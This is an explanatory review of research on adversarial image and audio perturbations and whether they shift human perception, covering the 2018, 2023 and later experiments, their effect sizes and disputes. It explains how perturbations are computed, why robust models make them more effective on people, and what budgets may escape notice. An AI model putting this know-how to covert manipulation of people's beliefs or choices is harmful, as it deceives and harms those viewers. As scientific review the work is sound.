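# Could hidden changes in AI-generated images, video and sound steer what people believe and choose?

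## The suspected threat and how it can be measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image, or to the samples of a sound recording, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "bear" or "truck". A perturbation can make it label a picture of a bear "truck", while a person still sees a bear. Since 2013 computer scientists have mostly studied these perturbations as a weakness of machines. A smaller body of research asks whether people are also sensitive to them, and several of these researchers have raised the possibility that altered pictures, video or sound could shift the opinions, purchases or votes of people who notice nothing wrong.

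### Origin of the concern

The idea goes back to Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The team, centred on Google Brain, showed people perturbed photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that the perturbations pushed their answers in the intended direction. It then suggested that someone might affect an election by altering a politician's photograph to make the face look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. The preprint described how someone could train several networks on human ratings of how trustworthy faces look, compute perturbations that raise or lower the predicted rating, and place the resulting pictures in news reports or political advertising. More speculatively, the team suggested that a machine could perhaps find pictures that affect human emotion or behaviour in the way supernormal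 stimuli do. These are exaggerated signals that set off a natural response more strongly than the real thing does, such as the begging of cuckoo chicks, which leads other birds to feed them ahead of their own young. The team tested neither idea. Its participants told cats from dogs, spiders from snakes and broccoli from cabbage. Press coverage seems to have been less restrained, with MIT Technology Review titling its 2018 article *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos*.

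Five years later, a group with many of the same members published *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that an effect too weak to matter for any one person could still be reliable across a population, and that software can produce the altered images automatically and in very large numbers. The researchers compared their finding with priming, in which an earlier stimulus changes a person's response without the person recognising its influence. They thought perturbations were different because a viewer may take the stimulus for noise and an attacker can aim it at a specific result. A perturbation might make a politician's photograph slightly more cat-like, they wrote, but whether one could make the politician seem more trustworthy remained an open question.

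Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) also warned, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, that knowledge of this kind could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both Google papers, gave the strongest warning in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He described losing two hours at a time to Twitter, where a simple algorithm only rearranges existing posts, and said he would not stand a chance against video, audio and text generated live for his brain. He was arguing by analogy from making a picture of something else look slightly more like a cat to controlling what a person buys or believes, and most of the steps in between are untested.

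### How a perturbation is computed

A digital photograph is a table of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, holds 150,528 values. The classifier turns these values into a probability for each class. Raising one value, such as the red value of a single pixel, changes the probabilities slightly. The gradient gives, for every value in the picture, the rate at which the probability of a chosen class rises or falls as that value increases.

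Veerabadran and colleagues used a standard method that repeats one short step. To push a picture x₀ towards class y, the program computes

xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ log P(y | xₙ)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε )

Here P(y | xₙ) is the probability that the network gives to class y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The program uses only the sign of each sensitivity. It moves every value by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the score, then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its changes largely cancel out. In a perturbation, over 150,000 small changes all raise the score of the same class, so their effects add up.

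The method can target people only indirectly, because nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain. Perturbations often transfer, meaning that a change computed on one network also misleads another with a different design or training. A change that works on several networks at once is more likely to work on one more, so Elsayed and colleagues optimised against ten networks together and treated the human viewer as an eleventh. They also put a layer in front of each network to imitate how the eye blurs anything away from the centre of gaze, although Veerabadran and colleagues later did not find a reliably strong gain from that layer.

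Researchers cap the size of a perturbation in two ways. The pixel limit, written ε, is the most that any single value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. The pixel budget caps the overall size of the perturbation, which researchers calculate by rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, Gaziv and colleagues put the largest possible distance between two pictures at about 388 and the typical distance between two ordinary photographs at about 130. People can still recognize objects after random changes of up to about 30.

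Each measure can be roughly converted into the other. At that picture size, a pixel limit of 2 allows a total change of at most about 3 on the budget scale, a limit of 16 allows about 24, and a limit of 32 about 49. A pixel budget of 30, spread evenly, would move every value by about 20 levels out of 255, but an optimiser can concentrate the change in the parts of the picture where it has the most effect. Two experiments described as using "small" perturbations may therefore differ tenfold in how much change they allow.

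### Invisible, ignored or unrecognised

Discussions of hidden influence tend to merge three different situations. In the first, viewers cannot see the change and do no better than guessing when asked to tell the altered picture from the original. In the second, they can see a faint grain or smudge but dismiss it as noise or a poor-quality file. In the third, they see the change, such as a warmer light or a slightly raised corner of the mouth, but do not realise that it has affected their judgement.

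The word "adversarial" does not settle which of these applies. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, a change meets the definition if it is designed to make the classifier err, whether or not people can see it. One famous perturbation, which makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon, is smaller than a single brightness level, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. The perturbations Elsayed and colleagues used, which could change each pixel by up to 32 levels, were large enough for people to notice on the screen.

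Psychologists have long disagreed over what should count as unaware. According to *Smelly primes*, a review of odours as primes, cognitive psychologists tend to ask whether a person could perceive the stimulus, while social psychologists require only that the person not know how it affected them. John Bargh and Ran Hassin, in *Human Unconscious Processes In Situ*, argue that unawareness of influence is the more relevant sense for everyday behaviour. That seems right for elections and shopping, where an edit can sway people even if they can see it. But studies showing that people overlook the influence of things they can see do not establish that pixel changes they cannot see influence them.

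Hidden influence is also hard to measure because a person may have been aware of it and simply not mentioned it. *Problems with Bargh's definition of unconscious* (Mind Hacks, 2014) objects that treating "not reported at the time" as "unconscious" leads experimenters to find hidden influence too often. The perturbation experiments face a similar difficulty. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two of the researchers, reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, even though the choices departed from chance. *Priming of awareness or how not to measure visual awareness* (Lin and Murray, 2014) explains that a researcher who relies on what people say about their experience can count such a result as partly unconscious processing. A researcher who relies on performance need not, because the better-than-chance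 answers may themselves show some awareness.

Awareness may also come in degrees. Lohse and Overgaard (2019), in *Emotional priming depends on the degree of conscious experience*, found that the effect of emotional faces on later judgements depended on how clearly people had seen the faces, and that faces reported as unseen had no effect. If that holds more widely, hiding a change from viewers or listeners also reduces its influence on them.

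The pictures that caused public alarm in September 2023 don't belong to any of these three situations for long, because anyone who notices the hidden word can read it and point it out to others. One picture showed seven people in evening dress walking down a bright street. The word "OBEY", formed by large areas of light and dark, appears when the picture is shrunk or the viewer squints. In *A New A.I.-Generation Technique Can Create Hypnotic Optical Art*, Whiddington traces such images to attempts at artistic QR codes with ControlNet, an addition to the image generator Stable Diffusion that lets users dictate the shapes in a picture. Commentators feared that brands would hide logos this way, and Whiddington likened the mood to the panic over subliminal advertising in the 1950s. The panda's perturbation is different because people find no meaningful structure in it even when it is magnified.

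### From altered pixels to a changed vote

For a perturbation to move a population, all of the following must hold:

1. The change survives delivery. Websites resize and compress photographs, which can destroy fine pixel patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues optimised their images to keep working when rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk to as little as half size or shifted sideways. Compression is a separate hazard, and their online participants had to use a computer, not a phone.
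2. It passes unnoticed, or at least arouses no suspicion. Ordinary viewers may ignore some grain, but a picture editor or a rival campaign can compare the file with the original.
3. It alters perception, so that the viewer's visual system registers something different, however faintly. Tests with cats and dogs bear on this link.
4. It alters evaluation. The face has to seem more honest, or the product more appealing.
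5. It alters a belief or a choice. A voter may find a candidate's face a little more honest and still vote for the usual party.
6. The effect lasts until it matters. Beside a "buy" button that may be seconds; before an election it may be weeks.
7. It reaches many people and pushes most of them the same way.

Success at one link is not evidence of success at the next, and strengthening one link can weaken another. For example, a larger pixel limit strengthens the effect on perception but also makes the change easier to spot. The argument from 2023 relies mostly on scale, which matters only at the last link, where it multiplies whatever influence is left. A perturbed portrait that doesn't change evaluations still won't change them if it is sent to a hundred million people.

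### Forced choice and the size of an effect

Most of the perception experiments use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of the offered answers. In a typical trial described by Elsayed and Mozer, participants see two copies of the same photograph of a vase, one altered so that a neural network classifies it as a cat and the other so that the network classifies it as a truck. They are asked, "Which image is more cat-like?", although neither looks anything like a cat. A participant unaffected by the perturbations will pick each copy half the time, so a rate reliably above 50 per cent for the cat copy suggests that the perturbations have an influence. Because both copies show the same vase, the answer cannot depend on the vase itself. This makes the test very sensitive, but it also means that participants cannot base their choice on what the picture shows, as people normally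 would.

Informal versions can mislead. When Sohl-Dickstein showed such a pair to his audience, he estimated that the show of hands favored the predicted picture by about 60 to 40. The controlled experiment he presented later in the same talk found a bias of two or three points. People in the lecture hall could see each other's hands, which may have influenced their choices.

If 52 out of 100 answers favour the predicted picture, the effect is 2 percentage points above the 50 expected from guessing. It can also be described as a 4 per cent increase, which makes the same result sound twice as large. This is the score that would happen if the person guessed on 96 trials, getting half of them "right", and the perturbation settled the other four. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. If that standard deviation is 11 points, d is 2/11, or about 0.18,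 just under the 0.2 that by convention counts as small. These figures are close to those for the weakest perturbation in one experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, who report 52 per cent and a d of 0.18. The 11 points follow from those two numbers.

The d of 0.18 depends partly on how many trials each participant completed. Each participant judged 96 pairs at four strengths of perturbation, or 24 pairs at each strength if the split was even. With 24 trials, guessing alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 points in people's scores, which accounts for nearly all of the spread. With more trials per person, the same 2-point effect would have produced a larger d. A d of 0.18 from this test therefore does not indicate the same strength of influence as a d of 0.18 from a study in which people rate a policy.

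An effect can be both weak and reliable. If one person answers 100 questions, a score of 52 could easily be luck. Pooling 24 answers from each of the 389 people in that experiment gives more than 9,000 answers and reduces the standard error to about half a point, well below the 2-point effect. Adding participants makes the average more precise but does not strengthen the influence on any of them. The average also doesn't show how the influence is distributed, since 52 per cent could come from a slight push on everyone or a stronger one on a few. Mind Hacks makes a related criticism of priming research, which finds a factor by comparing groups and then attributes it to the reasoning of individuals. The experiment measured forced guesses about which of two nearly identical pictures looks more like a cat, from people with no prior opinion on the matter. It did not measure votes, where a 2-point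 shift would decide a close election.

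## Perturbations built to fool machines, tested on people

People with time to look at a photograph of a cat will almost always call it a cat, so their answers won't reveal a weak push towards "dog". Elsayed and colleagues therefore made the task hard. Their participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dim room and saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random black-and-white patterns, called masks, then appeared for 20 milliseconds each to interrupt visual processing of the photograph. Under these conditions people make mistakes even with unaltered photographs, and a perturbation can add to them. The short exposure was also meant to make human vision more like the networks in the experiment, which passed information only forwards. The brain also has many connections that run back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, but a glimpse gives them little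 time to act.

### The 2018 experiment

Thirty-eight people took part. Each session used one pair of categories, such as cats and dogs, with a button for each. The program could change each pixel's value by at most 32. The blurring layer in front of the ten networks was set using the viewing distance and measurements of macaque eyesight, so that the program would not use its allowed change on details no viewer would see. The team kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks, then tested them on two networks that had not been used to make them. Those two misclassified the pictures as intended in 57 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the category.

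Most participants were less accurate with the perturbed pictures than with clean ones, including 29 of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs. But any grain this strong could make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the team also showed photographs with the perturbation turned upside down to test whether its pattern mattered. The upside-down perturbation is just as strong and has the same textures, but it no longer lines up with the photograph's edges and surfaces. It changed the two outside networks' answers on no more than 1.5 per cent of pictures.

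People were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. This was true of 22 of 35 participants for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, where the difference only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the upright perturbations had raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

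On some trials, neither available answer was correct. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, a participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog", this time with a limit of 40. Hiding part of an airplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so any bias in the answers must come from what the perturbation adds. In all three groups, people chose the intended answer more than half the time, most clearly with spiders and snakes. The bias appeared when they answered quickly and was not statistically significant when they took longer. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people felt surer, and so answered faster, when a perturbation had worked. The pattern would also fit an effect that fades as people think.

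The team concluded that the pictures fool people only when time is short, but its evidence was weak. It invited readers to look at the printed examples and ran an email survey in which 13 participants judged, at their own pace, a single picture of a spider that many had taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a fuller check with 50 people, who sorted cats and dogs with as much time as they liked. Their error rate was 13.5 per cent with the misleading perturbations and 8.9 per cent in the control condition.

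Some of the effect therefore persists when people have time to look, but this also gives a reason for doubt. A perturbation the right way up may cover the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the same pattern upside down leaves them visible. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the 2018 result. It cannot easily explain the trials in which both available answers were wrong.

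### Pairs of pictures without a time limit

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported three experiments, which they number 2 to 4 because they count the 2018 study as Experiment 1. They dropped the time limit on viewing and cut the limit on each pixel's change to 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants, recruited online in North America, saw two versions of one photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" To keep only people who were paying attention, the researchers mixed in eight easy questions, such as a plain photograph of a dog beside one of a cat, and ended the session early for anyone who failed one of them, or two in Experiment 4.

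In Experiment 2, the most natural test, 389 people chose between two pictures of the same thing, such as a cat. One was perturbed to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. But a perturbation might raise the score just by sharpening the photograph and lower it by blurring, in which case people could match the networks by picking the sharper picture.

In Experiment 3, 396 people saw two copies of a photograph of something other than the target. One copy had the perturbation and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right, so the changes were equal in size and similar in texture. A control test confirmed that the copy with the unmirrored perturbation still looks more distorted, and someone who sees no cat in either picture might choose it for that reason. The researchers report that perceived distortion did not account for the choices.

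In Experiment 4, the two copies of each picture were perturbed towards different targets, such as "cat" for one copy of an omelette picture and "truck" for the other. The 389 participants were asked which copy was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others. Someone who always prefers the sharper or more distorted copy picks the same one both times. That choice agrees with the networks on one question and disagrees on the other, so the habit produces a score of 50 per cent. Participants can score higher only if their choices change with the question. The drawback is that the question barely makes sense, and people may have understood it in different ways.

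The experiments make up for one another's weaknesses. The question in Experiment 2 is not an odd one, since everyone has some idea of what makes one picture of a cat more cat-like than another. Sharpness could explain its result but not that of Experiment 4, and the same goes for distortion and Experiment 3. Confusion about the question would add noise to Experiment 4, but it would not tilt the answers consistently towards those of the networks. The tilt appeared in all three experiments and for every target category. It is hard to see what could have caused all of this except the content of the perturbations.

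Averaged over the four pixel limits, the tilt was 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in each of the other two experiments. It grew with the limit. In Experiment 4 it was 2 points at the lowest limit, which was 2, so it must have averaged roughly 7 points at the three higher limits.

The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures had produced the result, or that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as textures in a plain sky, than to inconspicuous ones. Across pictures, the tilt in people correlated only weakly with the preference of an outside network (0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4). A network would therefore give an attacker limited help in picking the most effective pictures.

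The type of network made some difference. Convolutional networks, the older type, build up their analysis from small neighbouring patches of the picture, while attention-based networks can relate distant parts directly. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated Experiment 4 with each type, people chose the predicted copy on 51.5 per cent of trials with convolutional networks and 52.5 per cent with attention-based ones, a gap that could be chance. The difference was much clearer in Experiment 5, where people compared the two kinds directly at a limit of 16 and reliably judged the attention-based version to be more like the target (Cohen's d = 0.91). Perturbations from attention-based networks follow the edges in the photograph more closely, and people leaned slightly towards whichever copy had the stronger edges. They may therefore have been responding partly to faint lines along the contours.

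### What 52 per cent means

With the perturbation limit set at 2, participants in Experiment 4 chose the predicted copy on 52 per cent of trials. A neural network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3 per cent. Measured from the chance level of 50 per cent, the perturbations' effect on that network was almost eighteen times their effect on people.

Both copies showed the same omelette, so the omelette could not decide the answer. The figure does not mean that 52 people in 100 saw a cat, or that 2 in 100 did. When the researchers showed single perturbed pictures and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors, even at a limit of 16. Outside the laboratory, a viewer usually sees only one version of a picture and has plenty of other information. A shopper looking at a photograph of a kettle can also consider its shape, price and reviews.

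Neither article reports any measure of what participants believed or preferred, or of what they did afterwards. The articles also do not establish how well the influence was hidden. The grain in the 2018 study was visible by design. The 2023 article does not report how often participants could tell an altered picture from its original, and its control test for Experiment 3 shows that some of the distortion was perceptible. Elsayed and Mozer report that the choices felt arbitrary to participants, but this does not show that the changes were hidden, because a person can see the grain in both pictures and still feel that choosing the more cat-like omelette is arbitrary.

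*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people on whether they could see perturbations in bird photographs. Participants first saw clean and perturbed examples, then judged 50 pictures one at a time. They did poorly at the smallest limits, but recognised most of the altered pictures at a limit of 4 and over 80 per cent at 8. They were looking for changes, and the perturbations came from a different method, so these rates do not apply exactly to the pictures discussed here. The results still suggest that the 2-point effect came from changes most people would miss, and that much of the 7-point effect came from changes an alert viewer could spot.

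Forced choice also hides how many people would rather not answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its interface for human tests, because otherwise a lucky guess looks the same as recognition once an image has lost most of its information. Veerabadran and colleagues did not need such a button to show an effect, but with one they could have learned how often the perturbation gave people an impression they would act on without being made to choose.

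The Decoder's news article *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* misreported the study by claiming that watermarked AI-generated images can make people think of cats. The study tested no watermarks, only photographs from standard collections that the researchers had altered to mislead classifiers. Watermarks are designed to let a detector confirm where an image came from, not to raise a classifier's score for "cat". The article acknowledges at the end that SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, may work differently from the perturbations in the study.

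### The dispute over how far people agree with networks

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) was a strong early defence of the idea that networks can stand in for human viewers. The two psychologists, at Johns Hopkins University, worked mostly with "fooling images", patterns that show no object but that a network confidently labels as one, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. In the first, participants chose between the machine's label and a random one, and picked the machine's 74 per cent of the time. Later experiments used patterns like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch and computer models of solid objects. In every experiment, at least 81 per cent of participants agreed with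 the machine more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to counting people in this way. In one experiment, participants matched 48 pictures to 48 labels, so guessing would produce one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the machine. The critics calculated that this method would also count about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants as agreeing. Across the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people matched the machine on half the pictures. The critics therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and machine agreed.

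| Test | Participants above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, name the picture | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
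| Television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Models of solid objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The averages are all above chance, several well above it. Dujmović and colleagues argued that people were making educated guesses from obvious features such as colour and curvature. A picture with a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", could equally be a table lamp. When they offered the network's label alongside three wrong labels that also fitted the visible features, agreement with the network fell to 28.5 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. With random wrong labels, it was 49.8 per cent. They also made new static-like pictures that networks classified with confidence, but people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance.

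In their last experiment, the critics chose images that ten networks confidently gave the same label. When the alternatives were plausible, people picked the networks' label less often than if they had guessed at random. This counts against a simple version of the 2018 study's reasoning, that a picture that fools more networks will come closer to fooling a person. However, the pictures were patterns rather than altered photographs.

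Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. They worried that people might rely on superficial resemblance, so they set the machine's first choice against its second. Dujmović and colleagues replied that when a network is over 99 per cent sure of its first choice, its second may not be a hard alternative for people. The two groups also disagreed about eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even under forced choice, but they attributed this to the limits of the eye and the screen and thought it had little bearing on how people recognise objects. The critics pointed out that networks also fail when an object merely changes colour or pose, and people easily see such changes and disregard them.

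The two sides disagreed about whether networks are good models of human vision, but neither denied that some influence exists. Dujmović and colleagues accepted the 2018 result as real but small, since people's accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent on pictures that networks misclassified with high confidence. Veerabadran and colleagues agreed that the pictures in the 2019 study were far from subtle and that a viewer could make an educated guess about them. Their own experiments are not open to the complaint about measurement, because they reported average choices rather than the share of people who scored above chance.

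The complaint about easy alternatives still partly applies to Experiment 4, where each pairing set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. People could score above 50 per cent by sensing something soft or furry in one copy and something straight-edged in the other, without sensing a particular animal. The 2018 experiment did use similar categories, such as cats and dogs, but at limits of 32 and 40. Making one face look slightly more honest than another would presumably require a finer distinction than telling an animal from a manufactured object.

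Newer networks have not closed the gap. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust models, which engineers train on adversarial images so that small perturbations fool them less. Gaziv and colleagues have used such models to produce much larger effects on people than those reported in 2018 and 2023. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust classifiers confidently disagree, with one answering "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

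The four classifiers each matched individual people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The study's design keeps the classifiers' average near 50 per cent, because whenever one of a disagreeing pair matches the participant, the other must fail. The informative results are that people largely agreed with each other and no classifier was clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

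The test was deliberately severe, and the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. It shows how an attacker who uses a network to find ways of influencing people could waste effort. A program that searches for whatever raises one network's score may find a peculiarity of that network that means nothing to human viewers, and the attacker could discover this only by testing the pictures on people.

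### Speech that people hear as noise

Speech recognisers, the software behind voice assistants, ignore some features of a recording. An attacker can remove those features from a spoken command and shorten each speech sound as much as possible. The software still transcribes the result correctly, but people hear garble. The method's inventors asked listeners to write down what the clips said and reported that nobody managed to. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, thought this was too demanding a test of understanding and used forced choices instead.

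They ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online, about three quarters of whom passed the checks on attention and sound quality. In the first, listeners heard a clip played forwards and backwards and said which version contained English. They were right 70.6 per cent of the time, but only 63.8 per cent in a repeat of the experiment. When listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was speech, they were right 62.2 per cent of the time.

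The other three experiments tested whether listeners understood any of the content. Guessing would have given a score of 50 per cent in each. For the first, the researchers took the 20 phrases that people had most often recognised as speech and cut off the last word. Listeners had to complete "It is no use crying over spilled", for example, with either "milk" or a word from another phrase, and they chose correctly 67.6 per cent of the time. Seeing the options in advance might have helped them to hear the phrase, so in the next experiment the options appeared only after the clip had finished, and listeners scored 67.8 per cent. In the last experiment, they solved sums such as "six minus two", where mishearing a single word usually makes the answer wrong, and got 64.6 per cent right.

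These scores are 12 to 21 points above chance, far more than the 2 points for pictures at the lowest limit, but the clips had advantages that a perturbation lacks. They contained only damaged speech, with no stronger signal competing with it. Listeners knew that a "robot" had hidden English in the recordings, and they could replay them. A closer equivalent of a perturbed photograph is music altered so slightly that a speech recogniser detects a command while people hear only the music. Lepori and Firestone mention such recordings but did not test them, or measure whether any clip changed what a listener thought or wanted. Their listeners were also trying hard to make out the words, whereas subliminal audio tapes depend on a message affecting people who are not trying to hear it.

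## Perturbations designed with robust models, tested on people and monkeys

Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues tested perturbations that moved people's answers by less than ten percentage points on average. In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained far larger effects by computing their perturbations on robust models.

### Why a robust model works better

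Engineers make a model robust through adversarial training. For each training photograph, a program searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's error, within a set limit on how much the pixels can change. The program then adjusts the network to label the altered photograph correctly. After many repetitions, the network depends much less on faint patterns that a small change can add or erase. Any perturbation that still changes its answer has to alter something more substantial, often something people also use to recognise what they see.

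An ordinary network's answers are easier to change because they depend partly on fine patterns that people ignore. A search for the most efficient change will alter those patterns first.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, compared ordinary and robust networks using brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. They trained each network to predict how strongly small patches of the brain would respond to a picture, in three regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies and places. Most of the networks predicted these responses about equally well. The researchers then computed a small perturbation that changed one network's prediction and tested the altered picture on the others. Perturbations from ordinary networks had little effect on any other network, while those from robust networks carried over better, especially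 to other robust networks.

The contrast became visible when the researchers let each perturbation grow until it had changed the prediction by a fixed amount. Ordinary networks needed so little change that the pictures looked the same. Robust models needed much larger changes, and those changes made sense. The program made the picture more face-like to raise the predicted response of the face region, and turned people into background to raise that of the place region. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not test whether real brains respond as the models predict.

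### The nine-category experiment

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, roughly as long as the eye rests on one spot in normal viewing. After a blank grey screen, participants chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They had no time limit for answering, and no mask followed the picture.

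Each session included ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention should get right. The researchers used mistakes on these pictures to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, then corrected the other scores for it. The correction makes little difference. At the average rate of random answers, 4.9 per cent, a corrected score of 60 per cent corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 58 per cent.

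The perturbations came from four versions of one network design, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at pixel budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the program made one picture intended to push people away from the correct category and eight others, each intended to push them towards a different wrong category.

The version trained with a budget of 3 worked best. When its perturbations had a budget of 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the program aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would hit the target 11 per cent of the time, but comparing the result with chance understates the effect, because people rarely choose any given wrong category for an unaltered photograph. In a separate check, participants misidentified 11.6 per cent of unaltered photographs,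 an average of about 1.5 per cent for each of the eight wrong answers.

Several controls tie the effect to what the robust model added to the picture:

- Random noise with the same budget of 30 raised the error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.
- Blending in a faint photograph of the target category, again within the budget, did not move people towards that category.
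- The ordinary network's perturbations did not move them towards it either.

The ordinary network's failure is consistent with the 52 per cent result that Veerabadran and colleagues reported. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name the picture, and a bias too weak to change that name can still show up when people choose between two copies of the same picture.

The method also worked on pictures unlike those used to train the network. The target rate was 51 per cent for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55 per cent for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent when the program started from pure noise. The researchers also tried new categories, such as koala and lobster, with somewhat less success on average. They could often make one picture suggest two animals, so that some people reported a frog and others a bird.

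The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, under a new title, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The abstract makes the same claims without the numbers and drops the word "wormholes", the earlier name for small changes that lead from one perceived category to another. In a viewing-time test in the conference version's supplement, pictures altered with a budget of 20 misled people about as often after 800 milliseconds as after 200. The longer look did not help people recover the original animal, whereas the 2018 team had thought that its pictures fooled people only when time was short.

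### How large the changes were

A pixel budget becomes easier to picture as a change in brightness levels. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values, the average change per value is

average change in levels = 255 × pixel budget / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 × pixel budget

The average here is the root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight. It is about 6 levels for a budget of 9 and about 20 for a budget of 30. The budget of 9 was the smallest at which changes designed with the best robust model moved more than 10 per cent of answers to the chosen category.

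For studies that set a pixel limit, the table gives the largest total change the limit allows, assuming every picture is 224 by 224 pixels.

| Experiment | Pixel budget | Average change in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, lowest pixel limit (2) | at most 3 | at most 2 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeting first passes 10% | 9 | 6 |
| Supplement to the conference version, viewing times | 20 | 13 |
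| Veerabadran and colleagues, highest pixel limit (16) | at most 24 | at most 16 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main result | 30 | 20 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, pixel limit of 32 | at most 49 | at most 32 |

Elsayed and colleagues thus allowed a larger total change than Gaziv and colleagues did, but their perturbations raised the error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the size of the change alone cannot explain why the robust model's pictures worked so much better.

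If the program concentrates its whole budget of 30 in one quarter of the picture, the pixel values there change by about 39 levels on average and the rest of the picture doesn't change. Perturbations that redraw an animal's head may be closer to this case than to a change spread evenly across the picture.

### Whether viewers would notice

Gaziv and colleagues did not test whether people could tell an altered picture from an unaltered one. They called a budget of 30 small because random changes of that size barely affect recognition and ordinary photographs differ from each other by much more. Neither fact shows whether people can see the changes, since people can recognise a dog through obvious grain.

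Changes of this size are probably visible to anyone who looks for them. In the survey of bird photographs described earlier, people recognised most altered pictures at a pixel limit of 4, which corresponds to a budget of at most 6, although those perturbations came from a different method. In a pilot experiment, McNeal and Ratan Murty found that a budget of 5 was below the point at which people detect noise. But at that budget, the perturbations from robust models did not change even those models' own predictions much. The budget that probably escapes notice is therefore smaller than the one known to redirect people's answers, although budgets below 9 may have weaker effects.

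Participants saw each altered picture without its original, so someone who answered "fish" could not know that the photograph had once shown a dog. But that person did see something fish-like and could say so. The alteration is therefore closer to an unusually small edit of what the picture shows than to an influence that bypasses awareness. Viewers who know what the subject should look like might also notice the change, as a voter might if a familiar politician's face looked slightly different.

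### Whether people have adversarial examples

Gaziv and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. A successful search proves that a small change can alter what people see, but such changes may also exist where the search fails, because the model that guides it only partly matches human vision. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a closely related network, and the researchers take this gap as a sign that better models remain to be found. Those models should reveal changes that current ones miss.

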